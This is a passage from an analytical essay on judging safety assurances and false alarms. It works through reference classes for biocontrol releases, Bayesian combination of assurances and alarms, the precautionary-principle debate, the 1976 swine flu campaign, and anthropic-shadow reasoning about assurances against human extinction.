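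The formulas also don't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Franklin repeats an old puzzle about Jones, a Texan philosopher. If 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has statistics on Texan philosophers, what is the chance that Jones is a millionaire? Franklin says this problem is unsolved.

A compromise is easier when one class contains the other. A regulator could count the worldwide record as 20 extra South American cases with a failure rate of 13.1%, or 2.6 failures. Adding the 14 actual cases, none of which failed, gives 2.6 failures in 34, or about 8%. The number 20 is a judgement, but if there were dozens of regions, the differences between them would show roughly how much weight to give the worldwide record. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues more generally that making many predictions at once reduces the problem,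 although purely statistical tools cannot solve it for a single case.

### Fixing the list before looking at the outcomes

It is safer to define the reference class before counting the cases in it. A good model comes from a dispute about whether Europe or the United States regulates risks more cautiously. Earlier researchers compared prominent cases, such as genetically modified food. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, instead set out to list every risk that somebody might regulate and then draw from the list at random.

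They gathered 403 lists of risks from 252 publications, containing 11,992 entries. After removing risks from other parts of the world, dropping unsuitable entries and merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 of them at random. Building the list took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year. Two more people spent another year categorising the risks and scoring the sample.

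The political scientist David Vogel argued from prominent cases that American rules had generally been stricter until about 1990 and European rules afterwards, with a complete reversal in some cases. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) reply in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that only 5% of 100 randomly sampled risks showed a complete reversal, and they attribute the disagreement mainly to how each side chose its cases. They were defending their own book, and the 5% figure is a harsh test of Vogel's argument, because his broader claim was about a shift towards stricter rules in Europe relative to America. In the sample, 21 risks moved towards greater European caution and 14 towards greater American caution. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly one time in three.

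The list had its own bias, since most of the sources were academic studies of which dangers people worry about, and all were in English. A food additive that never worried anybody would probably be missing, so the list would be a poor sampling frame for safety assurances. A register that officials have to keep, such as one of drug approvals, would be better.

Once the frame is fixed, the compiler must decide which entries make a claim definite enough to test. Hammitt and colleagues removed 122 entries that weren't really risks or were too vague to study, including "lifestyle" and "friend does not appreciate a gift". An advertisement that calls a company's products safe should be removed for the same reason. The remaining entries should be dated statements that name a harm, a place and a period. The place can determine whether an assurance failed. For example, if the assurance about the cactus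 moth covered only the Caribbean islands, the harm in Florida was not a failure. But Hinz and colleagues think the moth's spread to the United States was foreseeable, so a compiler could reasonably count harm in neighbouring countries too, provided the same rule applies to every agent.

The compiler also needs a threshold for harm and a time limit. Hinz and colleagues counted attacks in the field on native or useful plants, but not attacks seen only in laboratories or on invasive relatives of the weed. Their time limit is less satisfactory because it depends on an outcome. They stopped at 2008, the year of the latest release known to have caused an attack, and assumed that newer agents had not had enough time. This excludes later agents with clean records. Suckling and Sforza counted 55 more agents up to 2012. If all 55 were harmless, including them would lower the 13.1% to 11.7%. It would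 be fairer to follow every agent for the same period, say ten years, and leave out any released too recently.

Many cases are partial failures. Hinz and colleagues grade cases as brief outbreaks, spillover onto related plants that stops when the weed declines, or sustained attacks. Of their 132 cases, 14% were brief, 44% were spillover and 33% were sustained, and the rest had too little information to grade. Recording the grade lets readers apply their own threshold for failure. Doubtful cases also need a written rule. When a single agent had been released against four weeds in one country and then attacked another plant, the researchers usually couldn't tell which release was responsible, so they counted all four. This rule is defensible, but it makes releases look more harmful than they were.

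Two people should code the cases separately, because even careful coders differ. Hammitt and colleagues had two researchers score each risk for each year on a scale from −1 (the United States stricter) to +1 (Europe stricter). Their scores differed by about 0.1 on average, roughly the size of the shift the study found towards Europe being stricter. Some of the difference came from cases where the researchers had little evidence about European rules but thought such rules existed. One scored these as a tie and the other scored the United States as stricter. Both sets of scores still showed the same trend over time.

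The same thing would happen with assurances whenever nobody had looked for harm. One coder would write "held" and another "unknown", so the failure rate would depend on how trusting the coder was. "Unknown" is the better entry unless somebody checked for harm.

The people who grade the harm should not have read the promise, and those who rate the promise's strength should not know its outcome.

### Features that justify a separate group

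People often cite five features when arguing about which past assurances a new one resembles. Each feature should help define the reference class only if failure rates vary with it.

The amount of testing is the criterion with the most evidence behind it. Sustained attacks fell as host tests improved, and although the fall may have other causes too, it is large enough to justify putting untested and well-tested agents in separate reference classes.

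Novelty probably matters too. Africa outside South Africa, and the Pacific islands, had fewer attacks per release than average. Hinz and colleagues suggest that these regions often reused agents that had already worked safely elsewhere, or that fewer people there were looking for damage. If agents were reused because they had been safe, repeat releases are a poor guide to a new beetle. The estimate for a beetle that nobody has released before should therefore start from the rate for agents (13.1%), not the lower rate for releases (8.0%).

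The financial interest of the person giving the assurance is harder to study. The history of leaded petrol shows how a company's stake can distort the evidence, but none of the registers in this report compares assurances from sellers with those from independent experts. Compilers could easily record who gave each assurance and who paid for the tests. However, sellers give most early assurances, so there would be few independent ones to compare. If 95 of 100 came from sellers and none of the other five failed, the upper limit on the independent experts' failure rate would still be 45% by the exact version of the rule of three, so the comparison would show little.

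Assurances against an intelligent adversary belong in a separate group even without such data. Suppose a hotel lock opens for one wrong key in 10,000. A guest who tries the wrong door by mistake will almost certainly not get in, and the lock will have a nearly perfect record after years of such mistakes. But a burglar will look for the flaw, and once one finds it, others can use it on every door. A record of accidents is therefore a poor guide to assurances about theft, fraud or sabotage. The weed agents don't pose this problem, because insects don't deliberately look for plants that were left out of the tests.

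Severity matters because worse harms are usually rarer, as they were among the weed agents. A rate for mild harms should not be used as a rate for disasters unless we know how the two are related. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of large impacts that nobody has seen. Few technologies have such a well-understood relationship between severity and frequency.

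Severity also needs to be defined in advance. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) compared 15 European laws and court decisions by how severe the possible harm was, how strong the evidence was and what officials did. The review found it unclear how much danger and how much uncertainty were enough to justify precaution. Coders would probably disagree as well if they had to apply a word like "serious" without a definition.

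Using all five features at once would be a mistake. Five yes-or-no features make 32 groups, so the 457 weed agents would average about 14 per group. If a group that size had no failures, its true rate could still be as high as 19%, which is higher than the average for all weed agents. The record usually has enough cases for only one or two features.

### Can the choice be bent to suit a conclusion?

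Cheng warns that lawyers who manipulate the reference class enough can reach any background risk they want. Juries can't be relied on to solve this by rejecting silly classes, such as women who like sushi and drive red cars, because lawyers know not to propose them. Each side instead offers a plausible class that favours its client.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that there is never a clearly correct class and that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition, although this matters more in some cases than others. Past coin tosses are a very reliable guide to the odds of the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on the data chosen, which insurers can tolerate. For political events, the classes are much fuzzier. The essay quotes the forecasting researcher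 Philip Tetlock, who remarked that Greece leaving the euro might have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

Fixing the class before counting cases makes it harder to bend the class toward a preferred answer, but doesn't prevent it, because everyone who argues about nuclear power already knows about Chernobyl and can choose a rule that includes or excludes it. It is better to have people on both sides propose classes and then publish the rate for each one. Franklin points out that the choice hardly matters if the rates are close. For the beetle, the chance of a sustained attack is 1% in the narrower class and 3.9% in the wider one. A regulator who would accept a 5% risk can use either class, but one who would accept only 2% has to decide between them.

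Later cases can sometimes settle which reference class to use. Someone in 1990 who used the record of agents released before 1961 would have expected about 12% of new agents to make sustained attacks. So far 1% have, so the old class was a bad guide, and anyone who still prefers it has to explain why. A class chosen only because it gave a convenient number would probably fail the same test. But the test needs a steady supply of new cases and someone to check their outcomes.

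Sometimes the plausible classes give rates as far apart as 1% and 50%, and there are no later cases to test them on. Franklin says any combination of such figures is unreliable, even if it happens to be correct. The two sides then have to argue about which features matter, as Green does when comparing modified organisms with invasive species rather than with ships or bridges. Biologists can investigate part of Green's claim by checking how often modified crops have established themselves in the wild and whether they spread as invasive plants do.

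## Should failed assurances be set off against false alarms?

People often answer a list of failed assurances with a list of false alarms, and with good reason, because seeing both reminds readers that both kinds of mistake happen. Someone who has read only about the *Titanic*, thalidomide and Chernobyl may come to distrust every assurance, including the sound ones, while someone who has read only about saccharin and the MMR vaccine may dismiss every warning.

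If a sceptic names ten failed assurances and an optimist names ten false alarms, the two lists do not cancel out. They are the same length only because each side stopped at ten. Even complete counts would not settle a dispute about a particular technology, because the company usually vouches for a disputed technology while critics warn against it. To judge the dispute, we need to know how often harm has followed when a technology had both an assurance and an alarm.

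### Combining an assurance with an alarm

Suppose a reference class contains 20,000 technologies, 5% of them harmful. People give assurances for 80% of the harmful technologies and 95% of the harmless ones, and raise alarms about 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that, within the harmful group and within the harmless group, having an assurance doesn't change a technology's chance of an alarm. These invented rates produce four groups.

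| What people said | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance and alarm | 480 | 1,805 | 21% |
| Assurance only | 320 | 16,245 | 2% |
| Alarm only | 120 | 95 | 56% |
| Neither | 80 | 855 | 9% |

Of the 2,500 alarms, 1,900 (76%) are false, and of the 18,850 assurances, 800 (about 4%) fail. Among the technologies with both an assurance and an alarm, 21% are harmful. An alarm should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the risk of an assured technology from about 4% to about 21%, even though most alarms are false. Someone who set the two records against each other would find more than twice as many false alarms as failed assurances, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that the critics can be ignored.

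The odds form of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

odds of harm given both = prior odds × (assurance rate if harmful / assurance rate if harmless) × (alarm rate if harmful / alarm rate if harmless)

The prior odds of harm are 5 to 95, or 0.053. The assurance multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and the alarm multiplies them by 0.60/0.10, or 6. The resulting odds are 0.27, a probability of 21%. The assurance hardly changes the estimate because people give one for almost every technology. The alarm changes it a lot because alarms are six times as common among harmful technologies as among harmless ones.

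The answer also depends on the prior probability of harm, which comes from the reference class. If only one technology in 1,000 were harmful, the risk after the same assurance and alarm would be about 0.5%.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if assurances and alarms are independent among harmful technologies and also among harmless ones. Often they are not, because companies issue many assurances in response to alarms. If every alarm provoked an assurance, the assurance would add no information, and the risk given both would be 24%, the same as for the alarm alone. Companies might instead stay quiet when an alarm is well founded, which would make an assurance more reassuring, or they might defend dangerous products especially hard and ignore silly alarms, which would make it less reassuring.

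With the rates in this example, the risk is between 17% and 39%, depending on how the statements are connected. Even the lowest figure is at least four times the 4% risk for assured technologies in general.

Repeated alarms are also not always independent evidence. A second alarm based on a separate study with the same rates would raise the risk from 21% to about 61%, but ten newspaper articles about the original study should not raise it.

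Nobody has the data to replace the invented rates with real ones. Mazur's 18 true and 13 false warnings are not enough to calculate them, because he did not count the technologies that nobody warned about.

### When is an uncertain alarm worth acting on?

The rule from the Duluth experiment, that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss multiplied by its probability, applies to alarms too. Dividing both sides by the loss gives a threshold:

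act if the probability of harm > cost of precaution / loss

Suppose the harm would cost $100 million and a precaution that is certain to prevent it costs $10 million. The precaution is then worth taking if the probability of harm is above 10%. That probability is 2% for a technology with an assurance and no alarm, and 21% for one with both. Taking the precaution for 100 technologies of the second kind would cost $1 billion and prevent about $2.1 billion of harm. About 79 of the 100 precautions would turn out to be unnecessary, so the policy would look like a failure to someone who counted only mistakes.

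A more expensive or less effective precaution can also reverse the answer. If the precaution cost $30 million, the threshold would be 30%, and the same alarm would not justify it. The alarm would also not justify a $10 million precaution that prevented only 40% of the harm, because the threshold would be 25%.

In the original example, acting on a false alarm wastes $10 million, while ignoring a correct one costs $90 million more than the precaution would have. Ignoring one correct alarm is therefore as expensive as acting on nine false ones, so an equal number of each would be a bad record. The economist Talbot Page made this argument about environmental risks in 1978. According to a National Academies publication, he thought that when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, a reasonable doubt about safety may be enough to justify acting, even if harm has not been shown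 to be more likely than not. Waiting until harm is more likely than not means using a 50% threshold, which makes sense only if the two mistakes cost the same.

### Which mistake is worse?

In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991) argued that governments facing uncertainty should generally prefer false alarms. She distinguished "industry risk", the chance of rejecting a safe technology, from "public risk", the chance of accepting a dangerous one. She thought that anyone who wants to reduce industry risk by increasing public risk should have to justify it, although the benefits of a particular technology could still change the decision.

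Shrader-Frechette argued that regulating a dangerous technology differs from both science and criminal law. Scientists demand strong evidence before they announce an effect, but they are being cautious about what they believe, while regulators decide what happens to other people. Criminal courts would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one because the accused has the most to lose. With a dangerous technology, she argued, the public has the most to lose, since its members may die while the company loses money. The public also has less information and less money to protect itself, and has great difficulty proving what caused an illness.

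Shrader-Frechette's example is a toxic flame retardant, polybrominated biphenyl, that got into cattle feed in Michigan by accident. There was strong evidence of contamination by September 1973, but local newspapers published no detailed articles for another two years, and the larger Detroit papers published none for four years. Reporters who interviewed farmers then checked with the state's agriculture department and farm bureau, which denied the farmers' claims. By her account, nine million people ate contaminated meat.

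She also argued that money cannot compensate someone who has died, so nobody should impose a significant risk of death on people who have not freely agreed to it. She answered the objection that strict safety rules damage the economy by saying that people once defended slavery in the same way, and that a society should not use some people as a means to make others richer.

Her argument is strongest when a technology would benefit one group of people and might harm another, as with a polluting factory. Her critics dispute its assumption that wrongly rejecting a technology mainly costs its producers money.

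Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Trial Without Error* (1979) that a rule against trying anything without a guarantee of safety would have stopped the steam engine. He argued that people make technologies safer by learning from mistakes. Refusing one source of energy also means relying on another, which has its own risks, and more expensive energy hurts poor people most. He thought societies should balance preventing harms with keeping the resources to recover from them.

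Wildavsky also objected to adding extra caution after assessing a risk. The calculation already multiplies the probability of each outcome by how bad it is, so preferring caution afterwards counts the badness twice. This is a fair criticism of anyone who puts a high value on the lives at stake and also lowers the threshold. It does not apply to Shrader-Frechette's point about consent, because the calculation leaves consent out.

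In *Richer is Safer* (1980), Wildavsky added that American life had become safer as the country grew richer between 1870 and 1970, so expensive precautions might cause deaths by making people poorer. The sociologist James Short reviewed a later book by Wildavsky in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). He accepted that policy should weigh benefits as well as harms, but pointed out that some of the gain in safety came from public health monitoring, which governments might not have done if they had followed Wildavsky's advice. He also thought Wildavsky paid too little attention to who benefits and who gets hurt.

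In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argued that precaution also harms people. Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Substitutes for asbestos carry risks of their own. He concluded that a strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, gives no guidance because it forbids both acting and not acting.

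One of Sunstein's examples is a limit on arsenic in American drinking water that would cost over $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about six a year to more than 100. Researchers had estimated that every $7 million to $50 million spent on regulation leads to one death, because the spending makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On those figures, the cost of the limit would lead to between 4 and 29 deaths a year, so the rule could save many lives or cause more deaths than it prevented. Sunstein admits that researchers dispute the link between regulatory spending and deaths, and the wide range of estimates is a reason not to rely on it much.

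Sunstein accepts that governments can reasonably regulate before the evidence is conclusive and should take unlikely catastrophes seriously, so his argument does not show that the two mistakes are equally bad. He argues that governments also need to count the risks of the precaution, which would raise the threshold for regulating. Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that placing the burden of proof on companies has the benefit of requiring them to research the risks of their products. That matters most for untested products, where both the probability of harm and the loss are guesses.

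### The swine flu campaign of 1976

The American campaign against swine flu tests both positions, because the flu could have done enormous harm and the vaccine injured some of the 40 million people who received it.

Hansen and Tickner report that the federal health department spent over $100 million and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. With legal and administrative expenses, the lawsuits probably cost about as much as the federal campaign, bringing the total to roughly $225 million.

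Later research suggests that the vaccine caused more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, the nerve disease that ended the campaign, than the first reports listed. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations in 1976, which would mean about 400 cases among 40 million people. It also reports that 3–10% of patients die, even with treatment, and that 20% still cannot walk after six months. At those rates, 400 cases would result in 12 to 40 deaths and leave about 80 people unable to walk after six months.

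Officials had to weigh this against the harm a pandemic might do. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, and the 1968 pandemic cost the economy $3.9 billion. Suppose vaccinating everybody could have prevented half the cost of another pandemic like the one in 1968. The campaign's planned budget of $135 million was then worth spending if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. At the actual cost of $225 million, the threshold rises to about 12%.

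The threshold is lower still if only deaths are counted. Vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and perhaps 60 to 200 deaths, but it would have prevented about 16,500 deaths in a pandemic. About a 1% chance of a pandemic would have been enough to justify the campaign.

Given what experts then believed about new strains of flu, officials could reasonably have put the chance above all these thresholds. Hansen and Tickner say the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control and recommended the campaign, and his colleague Donald Millar argue that the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed its small risk if swine flu had spread. They were defending their own decision, but the figures above support them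 on this point.

The thresholds are based on comparing vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, but officials had another option. One member of the committee that advised on vaccines suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials thought this would be too slow, because in 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the major outbreaks began. Stockpiling fits Wildavsky's advice to keep the ability to respond. In hindsight, it would have prevented the injuries. If the flu had returned quickly, the delay could have led to thousands of deaths.

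The evidence also changed during the year. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Congress's auditors later recommended that, when officials act on very limited data, they should set dates in advance for formally reconsidering the decision. Sencer replied that officials had done this in 1976 in substance, though not formally, according to a study of the affair in the National Academies collection. The European Commission's guidance on precaution, which Garnett and Parsons summarise, likewise calls for examining costs and benefits and for a review as new evidence arrives. Reviews reduce the cost of false alarms, because officials can stop a precaution before they have paid for all of it.

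The case fits poorly with Shrader-Frechette's division between industry and the public. The people who would have died in a pandemic and the people whom the vaccine injured were all members of the public, and taxpayers paid most of the bill. Her principle that money can't make up for a death applies on both sides. Her argument is therefore a much clearer guide to precaution against a factory's pollution than to precaution against a disease.

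### Do repeated false alarms destroy trust?

False alarms may also do harm later if people stop listening to correct ones. Suppose that after one needless evacuation, the share of people who leave when told to falls from 80% to 75%. If the next emergency puts 1,000 people in danger and kills everyone who stays, 50 more people will die because of the needless evacuation. Those deaths should count against the precaution, but only if trust does fall.

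People who work with automatic alarms provide some of the best evidence that false alarms weaken trust in later warnings. Engineers usually set these alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity so that they miss as few emergencies as possible, so most of the alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several studies in which operators who had experienced frequent false alarms trusted the system less, and responded more slowly or less often.

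Something similar happens with birds. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played a series of eight alarm calls to Australian magpies. When there was no sign of a snake, the magpies spent 59% of their time on the lookout after the first call and 9% after the eighth. When there was evidence of a snake, their vigilance stayed about the same throughout.

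Research on drivers is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that some simulator studies found drivers less willing to heed collision warnings from systems with many false alarms, while others found little difference. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system did not depend on it when it missed a hazard.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to public alarms about technology. Operators and magpies hear many alarms from one source and soon learn whether each was false. It may take twenty years to learn that an alarm about a food additive was false, and by then another organisation may be issuing the warnings. Trust might fall more slowly as a result, or people might lose faith in scientists generally because they don't remember who gave which warning.

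The swine flu campaign is often cited as a case of lost trust. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a claim that it "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". It is hard to tell how much of any backlash arose because the epidemic never came. People had also heard about the injuries, and Christopher Klein, writing for the History Channel's website, reports that Sencer and Millar blamed the government's agreement to protect manufacturers from lawsuits for making people suspicious of the vaccine. The failed assurance about the vaccine may have damaged trust more than the false alarm about the flu did.

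Missed alarms damage trust too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) compares volcanic crises. In 1976 officials evacuated people from around La Soufrière, a volcano in the Caribbean, and the feared eruption never came, but later assessments judged the evacuation justified. Failures to warn people before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Ontake in Japan brought lasting criticism. These cases show that an agency can't protect its reputation simply by warning less. But they are a handful of famous eruptions, and the disasters among them were bound to be remembered, so they can't show which mistake usually damages trust more.

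The same study suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, instead of as predictions. In the invented example, critics who warned that a technology would cause harm would be wrong four times out of five. If they instead gave it a one-in-five chance of causing harm, they would be about right, and people could compare that chance with the cost of a precaution.

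## What can the record say about assurances against human extinction?

Lists of failed assurances usually exaggerate how often assurances fail, but the bias is reversed for assurances against human extinction. If a promise that a technology would not wipe out humanity had been wrong, nobody would be left to record it. Every such assurance on record has therefore held, and every warning that the world would end by some past date looks like a false alarm. A fixed sampling frame and dated quotations reduce distortions from selective recording and hindsight, but they can't correct this bias.

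For assurances against human extinction, the chance that a failure gets onto the list (r1 in the formula for recording rates) is zero, so the list contains no failures, whatever the true failure rate.

### Two assurances that held

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute", he said in 1982, according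 to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in a 1946 report. They concluded that burning air would always lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. They added that only bombs far larger than those then planned could heat the air enough for the problem to arise.

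The 1946 report came a year after the first nuclear explosion, so it can't count as an assurance about that test. The relevant assurance in July 1945 was the wartime calculation, which only insiders knew about. The government also kept the report secret until 1973. A compiler who included only public, dated statements would miss the wartime assurance, although the whole world was exposed to the risk.

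The second assurance concerns the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) answered in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Sun or other stars. Ellis and colleagues also expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost immediately, through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted but nobody has observed.

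*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, points out that the reasoning had changed. A 2003 safety study relied on black holes evaporating. The 2008 review claimed to follow on from that study but drew on a new paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who considered what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. The review also went further than their paper, stating that the collider's black holes "present no conceivable danger". Adding an argument that doesn't depend on evaporation strengthened the case, but it also suggests that the 2003 study was more confident than it should have been.

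The collider has run since 2009 without harming anyone outside it, so both assurances belong with the correct ones.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivors tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have killed them. The paper is about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces of past events. The shadow in the title is the set of histories that no observers could find in their own past, because those histories would have left no observers.

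The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives the model in its simplest form. P is the chance that a huge eruption happens in some period, and Q is the chance that people survive it. Suppose that 1,000 planets like ours each have P = 50% and Q = 10%. Eruptions strike 500 of them, and people survive on 50. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets where anyone can study the past, 50 have an eruption on record, or about 9%. In general the share is

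PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times the share recorded by survivors. If only 1% of eruptions were survivable, it would be about 50 times the recorded share. If none were survivable, survivors would never find an eruption in their past, however common eruptions were. The 2010 paper concludes that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

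Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already made a similar argument about events that could destroy planets. They thought that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years could not rule out that such events typically sterilise a region of space every thousand years. To avoid this selection problem, they used the date when the Earth formed. If planets rarely lasted long, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once in 2.5 billion years.

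### Does survival count as evidence?

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk. He holds that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence.

He explains the mistake with a fishing net. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she can't learn whether the pond has small fish from catching only large ones. But if somebody who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. In the case of extinction, humanity's survival is the filter, like the net, and it can also be evidence about the risk because survival is more likely if the risk is low.

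Extinction also differs here from ordinary survivorship bias. When an investment fund closes, it drops out of the average, but the researcher who calculates the average would exist either way. Extinction would remove the researcher too, so the researcher's existence is informative.

Thomas accepts that survivors see fewer eruptions than the true chance would produce, but thinks the 5.5-fold correction leaves out half the evidence. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods with one eruption, and are deciding whether the true chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. As before, 10% of eruptions are survivable.

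- Surviving 11 periods is about 281 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Given that people survived, finding exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2.
- Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by a factor of about 72.

The shadow argument uses only the middle step. Thomas compares this to judging a medical test without asking how common the disease is. With a long enough record, the best estimate is the observed frequency, as it is for a coin.

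Thomas supports this by imagining a second observer. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill studies the Earth's history from Mars, which has no eruptions. Jill would still have been alive if eruptions had wiped out humanity on Earth, so nobody doubts that humanity's survival is evidence for her. Jack knows everything about eruptions that Jill knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change Jack's estimate of the risk.

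If Thomas is right, a record of assurances that all held can be treated as ordinary evidence. Suppose there are N assurances against extinction, each with an independent probability f of failing. The chance that they all hold is (1 − f)ᴺ.

| True failure rate (f) | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
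| 1% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose someone thinks failure rates of 10% and 1% are equally likely, then learns that ten assurances held. On Thomas's view, the 1% rate is now about 72% likely. Someone who believes in the shadow replaces every number in the table with 100%, because anyone able to check will find that all the assurances held, and so still considers the two rates equally likely.

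The dispute matters less for technology than it might seem, because there are so few cases. Even on Thomas's view, the bomb and the collider rule out only failure rates above about 78%. Nobody has counted the other assurances of this kind, but 30 of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, far above the risks stated in the assurances. The record also rules out little about nuclear war. If nuclear war had carried a 1% chance of human extinction every year since 1945, humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving the 81 years until now.

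The dispute matters far more for natural risks. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and if the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this reasoning in a 2019 study but worried that it was biased, because people may need a long, safe history before they can do science. Thomas replies that if they do need one, the fact that people are now doing science is good evidence that their history was safe.

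The same reasoning applies to failed predictions of doom. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an online essay, argues that they should not reassure anyone, because people can only look back on a world that did not end. On Thomas's view, they are slightly reassuring. Survival refutes a prophet who was certain that the world would end in 2000. But if a scientist had warned of a 10% chance, and someone thought it equally likely that the scientist was right and that there was no danger, survival would lower the probability that the scientist was right only from 50% to 47%.

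### How existence might count

Thomas thinks people should match their confidence to the known chance of an event even when that event affects how many people will ever exist, but he admits that this step is controversial. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two of the main rules. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence supports theories that made it more likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from a larger group of observers.

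Suppose a danger falls between a planet's first and second generations, which are the same size. It has either a 90% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and both figures seem equally likely at first. Someone finds that she belongs to the second generation. How likely should she now think the 90% figure is?

| How she reasons | One inhabited planet | Very many inhabited planets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 10% | 10% |
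| Self-sampling from both generations | 10% | 16% |
| Self-sampling from second generations only | 10% | 50% |

She stays at 50%, as the shadow argument requires, only if there are so many planets that some are certain to be lucky and she compares herself just with other people whose planets survived. In his 2022 online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford similarly concluded that the argument works only if we assume many inhabited worlds and choose an odd reference class. He imagined catastrophes that can change the colour of the sky but kill nobody. People under an unchanged sky will tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past, but the colour gives them no information about the risk beyond what is in the record.

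Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that combines the two ideas. They multiply the chance that a person with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person from everyone in the reference class. In this example, with both generations in the class, the rule gives 10% for one planet and 16% for many. They also argue that any class large enough for the question leads to the same important conclusions. A class that leaves out everyone who lived before the danger is probably too small for a question about how dangerous it was. Their paper is a new preprint, and they promise a fuller theory of reference classes later. But under most of these approaches, as Thomas argues, survival is some evidence of safety.

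### Errors that left survivors

Some world-ending disasters would be visible from a safe distance. Giddings and Mangano noted that if cosmic rays made stable, fast-growing black holes, these would destroy white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, well before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The survival of white dwarfs would be good evidence even if the shadow argument were correct, because nobody's existence depends on them. But no such check is possible for vacuum collapse, another feared effect of colliders, because it would spread at the speed of light and destroy any observers it reached.

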